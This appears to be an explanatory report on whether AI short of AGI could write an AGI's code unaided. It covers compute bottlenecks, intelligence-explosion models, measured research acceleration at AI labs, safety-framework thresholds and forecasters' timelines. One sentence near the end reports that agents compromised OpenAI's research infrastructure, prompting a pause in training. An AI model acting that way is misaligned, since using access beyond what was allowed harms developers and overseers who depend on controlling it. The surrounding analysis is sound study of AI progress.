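All these agents had a numerical score to improve. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in their survey of 1,250 papers, nearly all of which concern improvement against a fixed outside standard. They rank the signals a system can use to judge whether it has improved, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and report that systems with stronger signals improve more. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a compatible result from a smaller sample, in which 31 of 45 self-improving systems were improving against a target that a machine could check exactly.

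The survey gives an overview of the field more than a measurement of it. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, a single person corrected the automatic sorting, and AI companies don't publish everything they do. Researchers also prefer problems with clear scores, so some of the pattern may reflect what they chose to study, although the failures fit the pattern too.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares papers written by coding agents with 200 human submissions to ICLR. An automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 and the human submissions 5.42. Chen and colleagues report that in such a comparison, the agents' papers looked worse once reviewers also examined the underlying code and results, and once people checked the reviews. Srikanth and colleagues cite a similar finding about research ideas. Judges have rated language models'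 ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrinks when somebody carries the ideas out.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) expect people and AI together to do better than AI alone at finding the large ideas that AGI may need. They point out that past breakthroughs often paired a new method with new data, after many dead ends. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. They may be right that collaboration is faster, but they present no experiment that compares it with AI working alone. An AI that succeeded alone, but more slowly, would still pass the test of writing AGI's code without new human knowledge.

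### Mathematics as evidence of originality

The strongest evidence that AI can have ideas of its own comes from mathematics. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. For some problems, a quantum computer needs to read far less of the data than an ordinary computer. The theorem rules out an exponential saving for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

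A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month. The conjecture, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The central idea of a proof made "with AI" could have come from either the people or the machine, so the Aaronson-Ambainis proof is the clearer evidence of what AI can do by itself.

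These results rule out the strongest form of the missing-ideas case, in which AI can only carry out ideas that people give it. Experts had tried for years to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and had not found what the proof required. The system may only have recombined known techniques, but most human mathematics does the same.

A weaker form of the case still holds. People had already stated both conjectures and recognised that they were worth proving, whereas AGI has no equivalent of a precise conjecture. A proof can also be correct without containing the kind of new concept that Benson-Tilsen doubted AI would soon produce, and it usually takes years to see whether other mathematicians adopt the concepts in a new proof.

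In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to transform AI development as it has mathematics. He shortened his forecasts, and gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. The inference has some force, because mathematical research was thought to require rare insight, yet systems that recently struggled with it now solve problems that experts could not. AI development is similar technical work, and the companies that build AI have strong reasons to automate it.

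The usual reply is that proofs are much easier to check than AI designs. Lean can check a finished proof conclusively without running an experiment, so an AI system can make a million attempts and easily discard the failures. Chi and colleagues needed up to 12 hours on an expensive chip to judge one attempt at a new training algorithm on a small model. Weco could not do enough runs to learn whether its improved agent was a better improver. Chen and colleagues' ranking also supports the reply, since mathematics has the best possible signal for judging attempts and research direction has one of the worst.

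This reply is sound but does not refute Patel's argument. Lean can confirm that an intermediate step is true, but not that it helps prove the theorem. Most true statements are useless for any given proof, so a system that finds a long, difficult proof must be good at choosing steps before their usefulness can be checked. That skill is a form of research taste, and it may carry over to choosing experiments.

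The certainty of a proof checked in Lean does not carry over to AI research. Lean would reject a proof that covered only small cases, but a training method that works only on small models can pass every small test. Its inventor finds out that it fails on large models when somebody trains one, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.

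## Whether code is enough without experiments and computing power

An AI that had written plausible code for an AGI would still need computing power, or compute, to find out whether the code worked. It would need some compute to run itself, some for experiments, and probably a great deal to train the finished AGI. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips would hold back an AI that could already do all the thinking.

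### Why nobody can judge the code by reading it

A programmer can often tell from reading a program that it sorts a list correctly, but nobody could have told from nanochat's code that the trained model would solve 7.6 percent of a set of word problems. That result depends on the model's weights, and there is no known way to predict them in detail without training the model.

Developers usually train small models first and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, according to Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). One of these properties was the average surprise L, which falls quite smoothly as models grow.

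The value of a new method is harder to extrapolate. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements to pretraining helped more at larger amounts of compute. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) supposes that a mixture of experts is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size might well drop it. TheOPPOSITE can also happen. Anthropic found that a method that worked on small models had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. An AI relying on small tests could therefore reject methods an AGI needs and keep others that fail at larger scale.

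To avoid this, it would need some experiments close to full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count how many a company can afford:

E = x × K_research / K_training

The number of useful experiments a lab can run depends on how much compute it has for experiments, how much it uses to train its largest model, and how much smaller than that model an experiment can be while remaining informative. Whitfill and Wu cite a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. That would pay for about 333 experiments if each could be a thousandth of full size, but only a third of one if experiments had to be full size.

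Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training GPT-6 Astra, the highest figure in Epoch AI's database of notable models. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so nanochat's run of just under four hours on eight of these chips used at most about 10²⁰ operations, millions of times fewer than Astra's.

Good models can need less computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since he said only "most". But even 10²⁶ operations is about a million times what a nanochat run uses.

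An AI without compute for experiments would have to get everything right the first time. Suppose the code involves 100 independent design choices, any of which could ruin the result, and the AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time. It would produce a working AGI in about 0.6 percent of attempts. The test lets the AI run its own experiments, since their results are not human knowledge, but it would need someone to provide the computing power.

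### The compute-bottleneck argument

Whitfill and Wu divide the inputs to AI research into compute for experiments and cognitive labour, meaning thinking done by people or machines. Suppose AI multiplies the labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. Research will speed up a lot if careful thought can replace many experiments, but if every promising idea eventually needs a large experiment, most of the added labour will go unused for lack of chips.

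Economists describe the difference with a formula for combining two inputs:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is now labour (not the average surprise), and γ is the weight given to compute. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, multiplying labour by 100 has these effects:

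| σ | Research effort after a hundredfold increase in labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as much, which is almost the maximum |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much |

With σ at 0.5, even a billion extra researchers could not raise research effort above twice its original level.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily compute and researchers' labour can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so a large shift towards compute would suggest that it can replace labour. With their basic model, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the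 model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates reach opposite answers from the same 27 observations, so they don't settle much. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This also keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second model still seems closer to the situation of an AI writing an AGI, if the benefits of the methods it needs appear only at large scale.

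Even a severe shortage of compute might only delay the AI, because the test has no deadline. Chips that can run one useful experiment a week can run more than 500 in ten years. The shortage would stop the AI if the organisers capped its total compute too low, or if an essential experiment needed more compute than the AI would ever have.

### Forethought's model of research returns

Eth and Davidson asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips. They start with "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which could do every task in AI research. ASARA would supply hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, because a company with enough compute to train a leading model can afterwards run that many copies of it. This might lead to what they call a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes AI improve faster and faster.

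Each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but the easy improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI that writes one research paper a month, and suppose that two papers double its efficiency, so that the same chips can then run two such AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

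A single number, r, captures the balance. It is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To double software once, the total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the work needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. If research input grows in step with software, twice as many researchers are available to do that work. Each doubling then takes

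2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. For r = 1.25 this is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so progress accelerates. For r = 0.8 it is 2^(0.25), or about 1.19, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes a month, the later ones go like this:

| | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 0.6 months | 2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.3 months | 4.8 months |
| First five together | 3.9 months | 7.3 months |
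| First ten together | 5.8 months | 24.6 months |

Taken literally, r = 1.25 implies infinitely many doublings in under eight months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do. But they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first fully automated systems.

The table also shows why the threshold of r = 1 matters less for writing an AGI than for an intelligence explosion. Even at r = 0.8, software becomes 32 times better in a little over seven months. If AGI required a fixed amount of improvement, and gains like these were enough, research could reach it even while slowing down.

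### Estimates of r

Analysts estimate r from past research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on 2024 work by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. For computer vision, Erdil's team measured research input by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning from less data by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. Whitfill and Wu call the same evidence imperfect and mixed, though compatible with an explosion if labour can replace compute.

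Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI in general was 1 to 4. They went higher than most of Epoch AI's figures because those leave out gains from post-training and entirely new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. Past researchers had more compute every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from bigger experiments. They may also have found easy improvements at each new scale, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing.

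Eth and Davidson gave a 30 to 60 percent chance of an intelligence explosion if people built AI that could fully automate AI research (ASARA), the number of chips then stayed fixed and nobody deliberately intervened. Their adjustment for fixed hardware is mostly judgement, and it is large enough to determine whether they predict an explosion, so the forecast is less solid than the formula makes it look.

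One reply to the compute bottleneck is that software progress also reduces the computing power experiments need. If someone found a way to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run, stop it as soon as they had learned what they needed, or concentrate on methods that require little training.

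Whitfill and Wu's model contains an objection to the first part of this. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the largest training run more efficient, so a company that always trains the largest model it can afford gains no additional full-size experiments. This is a serious problem for endless improvement but less so for building the first AGI, because the capability required for AGI doesn't change. If efficiency doubles, training a system at the AGI level takes half as many operations, and the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

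### What the model leaves out

The basic calculation of r leaves out the time training takes, and pretraining a leading model can occupy large data centres for months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. A chain of AI systems that each write a successor would need such acceleration to reach AGI quickly. A single pre-AGI system writing the full code would not have to retrain itself, but it might have to wait months to learn whether the code had worked.

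A bigger omission is the period before full automation. ASARA can do everything an AI researcher does, so many people would call it an AGI. The value of r measures how quickly ASARA would improve, not whether a less capable system could have written it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models that earlier period. The simpler models treat research ability as something that adds up across researchers, so enough first-year computer science students would eventually match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

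An explosion then requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone add AI researchers without widening the range of tasks they can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed number of researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both have wide ranges that go well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. The capability estimate comes from the length of the software tasks AI can complete, so it may be too high for research that has no clear score.

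In this model, if a tenth of the tasks still needed people, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to about 370 times what those people would achieve alone. But if we remove the people, as the test does, output drops to zero, because the remaining tasks are necessary and nobody can do them. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way before any AI could write an AGI without human help.

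Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training. A shortage of compute for either could prevent an explosion that the model predicts.

### A threshold in the feedback loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also looks for the point at which progress starts to feed on itself, and places it in the whole system of AI research, including laboratories, chips and people. The model resembles the way epidemiologists calculate whether an infection will spread:

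R = χa / h

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

If a is 0.5, χ is 0.6 and h is 0.25, then R is 1.2. If a backlog of experiments cuts χ to 0.4, R falls to 0.8, even though the AI is just as intelligent. The threshold therefore does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A mediocre AI whose improvements quickly reach its successor may exceed it even when a brilliant AI that waits months for every test does not.

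In the simplest version of the model, more compute speeds up research without changing R. The model can still accommodate the bottleneck argument, because Burtsev allows a shortage of experiments to lower χ, so compute can affect the threshold indirectly. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast improvements grow. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can grow by at most 20 percent every six months, however fast the researchers work.

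Improvements also spread between companies. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, neither passes the threshold of 1 alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. A study of a single company could miss this effect.

Burtsev's threshold is a better guide to acceleration than to whether an AI can write an AGI unaided. R can exceed 1 while people still make important decisions, and steady research could reach AGI with R below 1. In the model, progress within any one approach to AI gets harder near a limit, which ends the self-amplifying phase. Burtsev's scenarios put AGI halfway to that limit for illustration. If AGI instead lies beyond the limit of present methods, progress could accelerate for years and still fall short. Burtsev leaves a, χ and h for others to measure, so we can't yet use the model to determine which side of the threshold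 today's AI companies are on.

### How much progress comes from better methods

An AI with few chips would depend on algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines by the compute that better software saves in reaching the same level of ability. Estimates of its speed vary greatly:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of language ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They looked mainly at pretraining.
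- A December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is about sixfold a year, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*. It combines results from many benchmarks.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training.

After five years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of 243, a sixfold gain by nearly 7,800 and a 16-fold gain by over a million. The highest estimate is the least relevant to the first AGI, because it measures how little computing power developers need to match an ability that somebody has already achieved, and nobody has yet built an AGI.

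Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes, which supports Clark's view that AI can advance without frequent breakthroughs. They also estimate that better hardware and higher spending increase available compute about 3.75-fold a year, which is more than the older estimate of algorithmic progress but less than the newer one.

These measurements do not fully separate ideas from compute. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and a better one a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10²⁵ operations, however, they might be just 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this bias is small because companies probably compare methods every few months, before compute has grown much. That is plausible, but he is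 guessing at how companies calculate their figures, and he asks them to publish the data.

Some engineering work hardly shows up in such figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever larger groups of chips busy takes constant effort. A company that succeeds seems to have made no algorithmic progress, because its chips are only as busy as they were the year before. An AI that had to train an AGI on thousands of chips would need to do this work too.

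Data also matters, and a codebase does not include it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using publicly known methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Each experiment used no more than 10¹⁹ operations, so the results may understate the benefit of methods that help only at large scale. An AI that wrote an excellent model definition but had to use an old, badly filtered text collection would miss most of the efficiency gains, unless its data-preparation code could produce a better collection.

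According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, not only more compute, but that compute remains an important foundation for AI research. These claims are compatible because a new method can make a large training run unnecessary, yet researchers may have needed hundreds of experiments to find it. McCandlish has access to internal results, but outsiders can't see them or check how he weighs them.

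METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

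Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80 percent figure gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also buys more compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI. If only labour doubled, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

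The correction depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute as much as the model recommends. Tadepalli infers that it did from the company's incentives. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, notes that extra chips may get more expensive as a company diverts them from other uses. If so, AI would deserve more of the credit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, which would help settle the matter.

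Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher: "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR's reassuring forecast is about a company that can buy or reassign chips when its researchers run short. An AI writing an AGI on a fixed compute budget could not add chips, so it would have to choose its experiments much more carefully.

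## The milestones forecasters use and the dates they give

Nobody has run the test, and a confirmed pass would come too late to help a forecaster. Forecasters therefore watch for milestones that are easier to observe. These milestones require very different things, so two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree.

### An AI that builds its successor or replaces the researchers

Clark's milestone, "no-human-involved AI R&D", is worded much like the test. It means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor by itself. An AI that wrote most of the successor's code and left the rest to people would not qualify. But the successor doesn't have to be an AGI, so training a slightly better chatbot without help would be enough. In May 2026 Clark thought a demonstration with a weaker model could come within a year or two. He expected it to be harder with leading models, because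 they cost far more and take many people to build.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of them, the Automated Coder, as AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company could still rely on its human researchers for new ideas, so reaching this milestone would be little evidence that an AI could write the full code of an AGI without new human knowledge.

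The group's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is much more informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If those humans could eventually work out how to build an AGI, an AI that does their job better should be able to as well. The main doubt is whether that AI would already be an AGI, in which case it would not count. It might not be one if it were excellent at AI research but very bad at other work, such as running an office.

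A further milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Any such system would be an AGI, so it falls outside this report's question, which concerns AI short of general intelligence.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The company announced on September 6, 2026, that it had created the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

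OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured progress towards it, so its published data are more informative than the label. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Yet high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system, all of which the test forbids.

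*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. But they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A complete codebase needs code for both training and inference, so doing well at training would not make up for failing at inference.

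OpenAI could meet even its March 2028 goal without showing what its system can do alone, because the goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

### Shares of the work and levels of autonomy

In September 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude leads at 26 percent. This figure is closer to the test than the share of code Claude writes, because leading research involves some choice of direction. But the share can rise without people handing over any of their own work. Suppose people lead 74 projects and Claude leads 26. If Claude then takes on 50 small projects that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises to 51 percent, while people still lead the same 74, which may include all the most important decisions.

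A single percentage also doesn't show which kinds of work AI does alone. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy in each part of the model's development on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 4, AI plans and carries out work toward goals people set, and at level 5 it also chooses the research goals. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2 and never went above 3. These are one project's ratings of its own work, but they fit Chi and colleagues' finding that agents often tune a learning method without redesigning it.

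A paper by 35 Chinese researchers, "The Last AI Built by Humans", has a different five-level scale, which measures how much control AI has over its own improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what to learn next.
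4. AI also decides how to adapt after its release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three quarters were at levels 1 and 2, and about 29 (5.9 percent) were at level 5. The levels describe which decisions a system makes, not how well it makes them, so even a small system that is far from automating AI research could be at level 5. According to The Rundown AI, sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem.

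Even at level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. Some of this is compatible with the test, which also gives the AI an overall goal. But a person who repeatedly vetoed models could steer the design, as reviewers can by approving or rejecting an AI's work.

### Thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out levels of AI ability that call for stronger precautions. As of mid-September 2026, The Rundown AI reports, three of these frameworks had thresholds for automated AI research:

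- **OpenAI** places fully automated AI research and development at its Critical level. One sign would be a sustained run of model generations that each take a fifth as long as equivalent progress in 2024. At that point, its policy is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.
- **Anthropic** sets its threshold around AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that sharply accelerates development. The company acknowledges that this has been hard to apply.
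- **Google DeepMind** sets its threshold at fully automating a Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

The thresholds are meant to warn of danger, so they depend on speed and cost, which the test does not measure. An AI that could do all of Anthropic's research at a hundred times the cost of the company's staff could pass the test without being competitive. AI could also accelerate development enough to cross Anthropic's threshold while people still supplied the important ideas. The fivefold acceleration that OpenAI uses as a warning sign is well above the roughly twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, though the two figures use different baselines.

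### How the milestones compare with the test

| Milestone | Must the AI be short of AGI? | Must it write the complete code of an AGI? | Does it exclude new human knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trains its successor unaided | No | It must build a complete system, but not an AGI | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | No, but it could probably do so if the best people could | Largely, since it replaces human researchers |
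| OpenAI's research intern | No, but the present one is by most definitions | No, only well-defined tasks | No |
| Claude leads 26 percent of research | No, but Claude is by most definitions | No | No |
| Level 5 of the Chinese scale | No | No, it can redesign how AI improves | No, people may set objectives and veto releases |
| OpenAI's Critical level | No | It covers all AI development, but the product need not be an AGI | Yes, if automation is full |
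| Anthropic's threshold | No | No | Only if AI replaces the whole research staff |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | No | No, only one team's work | Only within that team |

None of the milestones requires the AI to be short of AGI, because their designers care about what a system can do and have little reason to ask whether it is already general. The milestones also don't require the AI to produce an AGI. Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, would require physical industry as well.

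The Superhuman AI Researcher would be the most informative of these milestones if it arrived well before Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because judges could then give the test to a system that was excellent at research but not yet general. If the two arrived within months of each other, judges would have little time to run the test.

### The forecasts

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
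|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor with no human involved | 60 percent or more by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
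| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 27, 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil, whose team at Epoch AI estimated the returns to software research, gave his forecasts in a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next". His 2040 date is for full automation, a much broader event than replacing AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2027, so the 13-year gap overstates their disagreement. A fairer comparison is between his 20 percent chance before 2029 and the group's 35 to 65 percent before 2028. These estimates still differ widely, especially since Erdil's allows an extra year, but both sides take the early dates seriously.

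None of these forecasts is for the test itself. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027 should probably also expect some AI to be able to write an AGI soon afterwards, but might think the AI would already be general. Patel's milestone raises the same problem.

Lifland and colleagues also assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is no longer safe to assume. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown. That summer, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, the chips assigned to similar models fell by another 59 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore delay AI research less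 than it seems to.

### What changed forecasters' minds

Clark relied on public measurements, including METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. By Clark's figures, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months. Many jobs in AI research, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours.

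Clark had less evidence of creativity. He cited a project in which a Google model attempted about 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions. The mathematicians involved considered only one of them interesting. He also found it a mildly discouraging sign that AI had produced no comparable insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's Move 37. The proofs of late 2026 have made this reason for caution much weaker, at least in mathematics.

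The AI Futures Project had moved towards relying less on task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate the quantity

speed-up − 1

They subtract 1 because engineers who get no help from AI work at 1 times their normal speed. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and AI's contribution doubles every six months, they will work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after 18 months. The hard part is deciding how large a speed-up would make human engineers unnecessary.

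All three of the group's 2026 updates moved its dates earlier. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo, the member most confident of fast progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the third update thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

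The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. The group points out that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Tadepalli's model, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55, employees would have to become about 2.6 times as productive to achieve that speed-up with a fixed supply of research chips.

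The group applied several methods to the new evidence, with these results for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
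| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on what companies and their staff report about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The February date is the least robust because it comes from keeping a small set of model runs that the group had considered unlikely, and it gets later when the runs must also match a slower estimate for May. The group calls its analysis of why the model went wrong highly preliminary.

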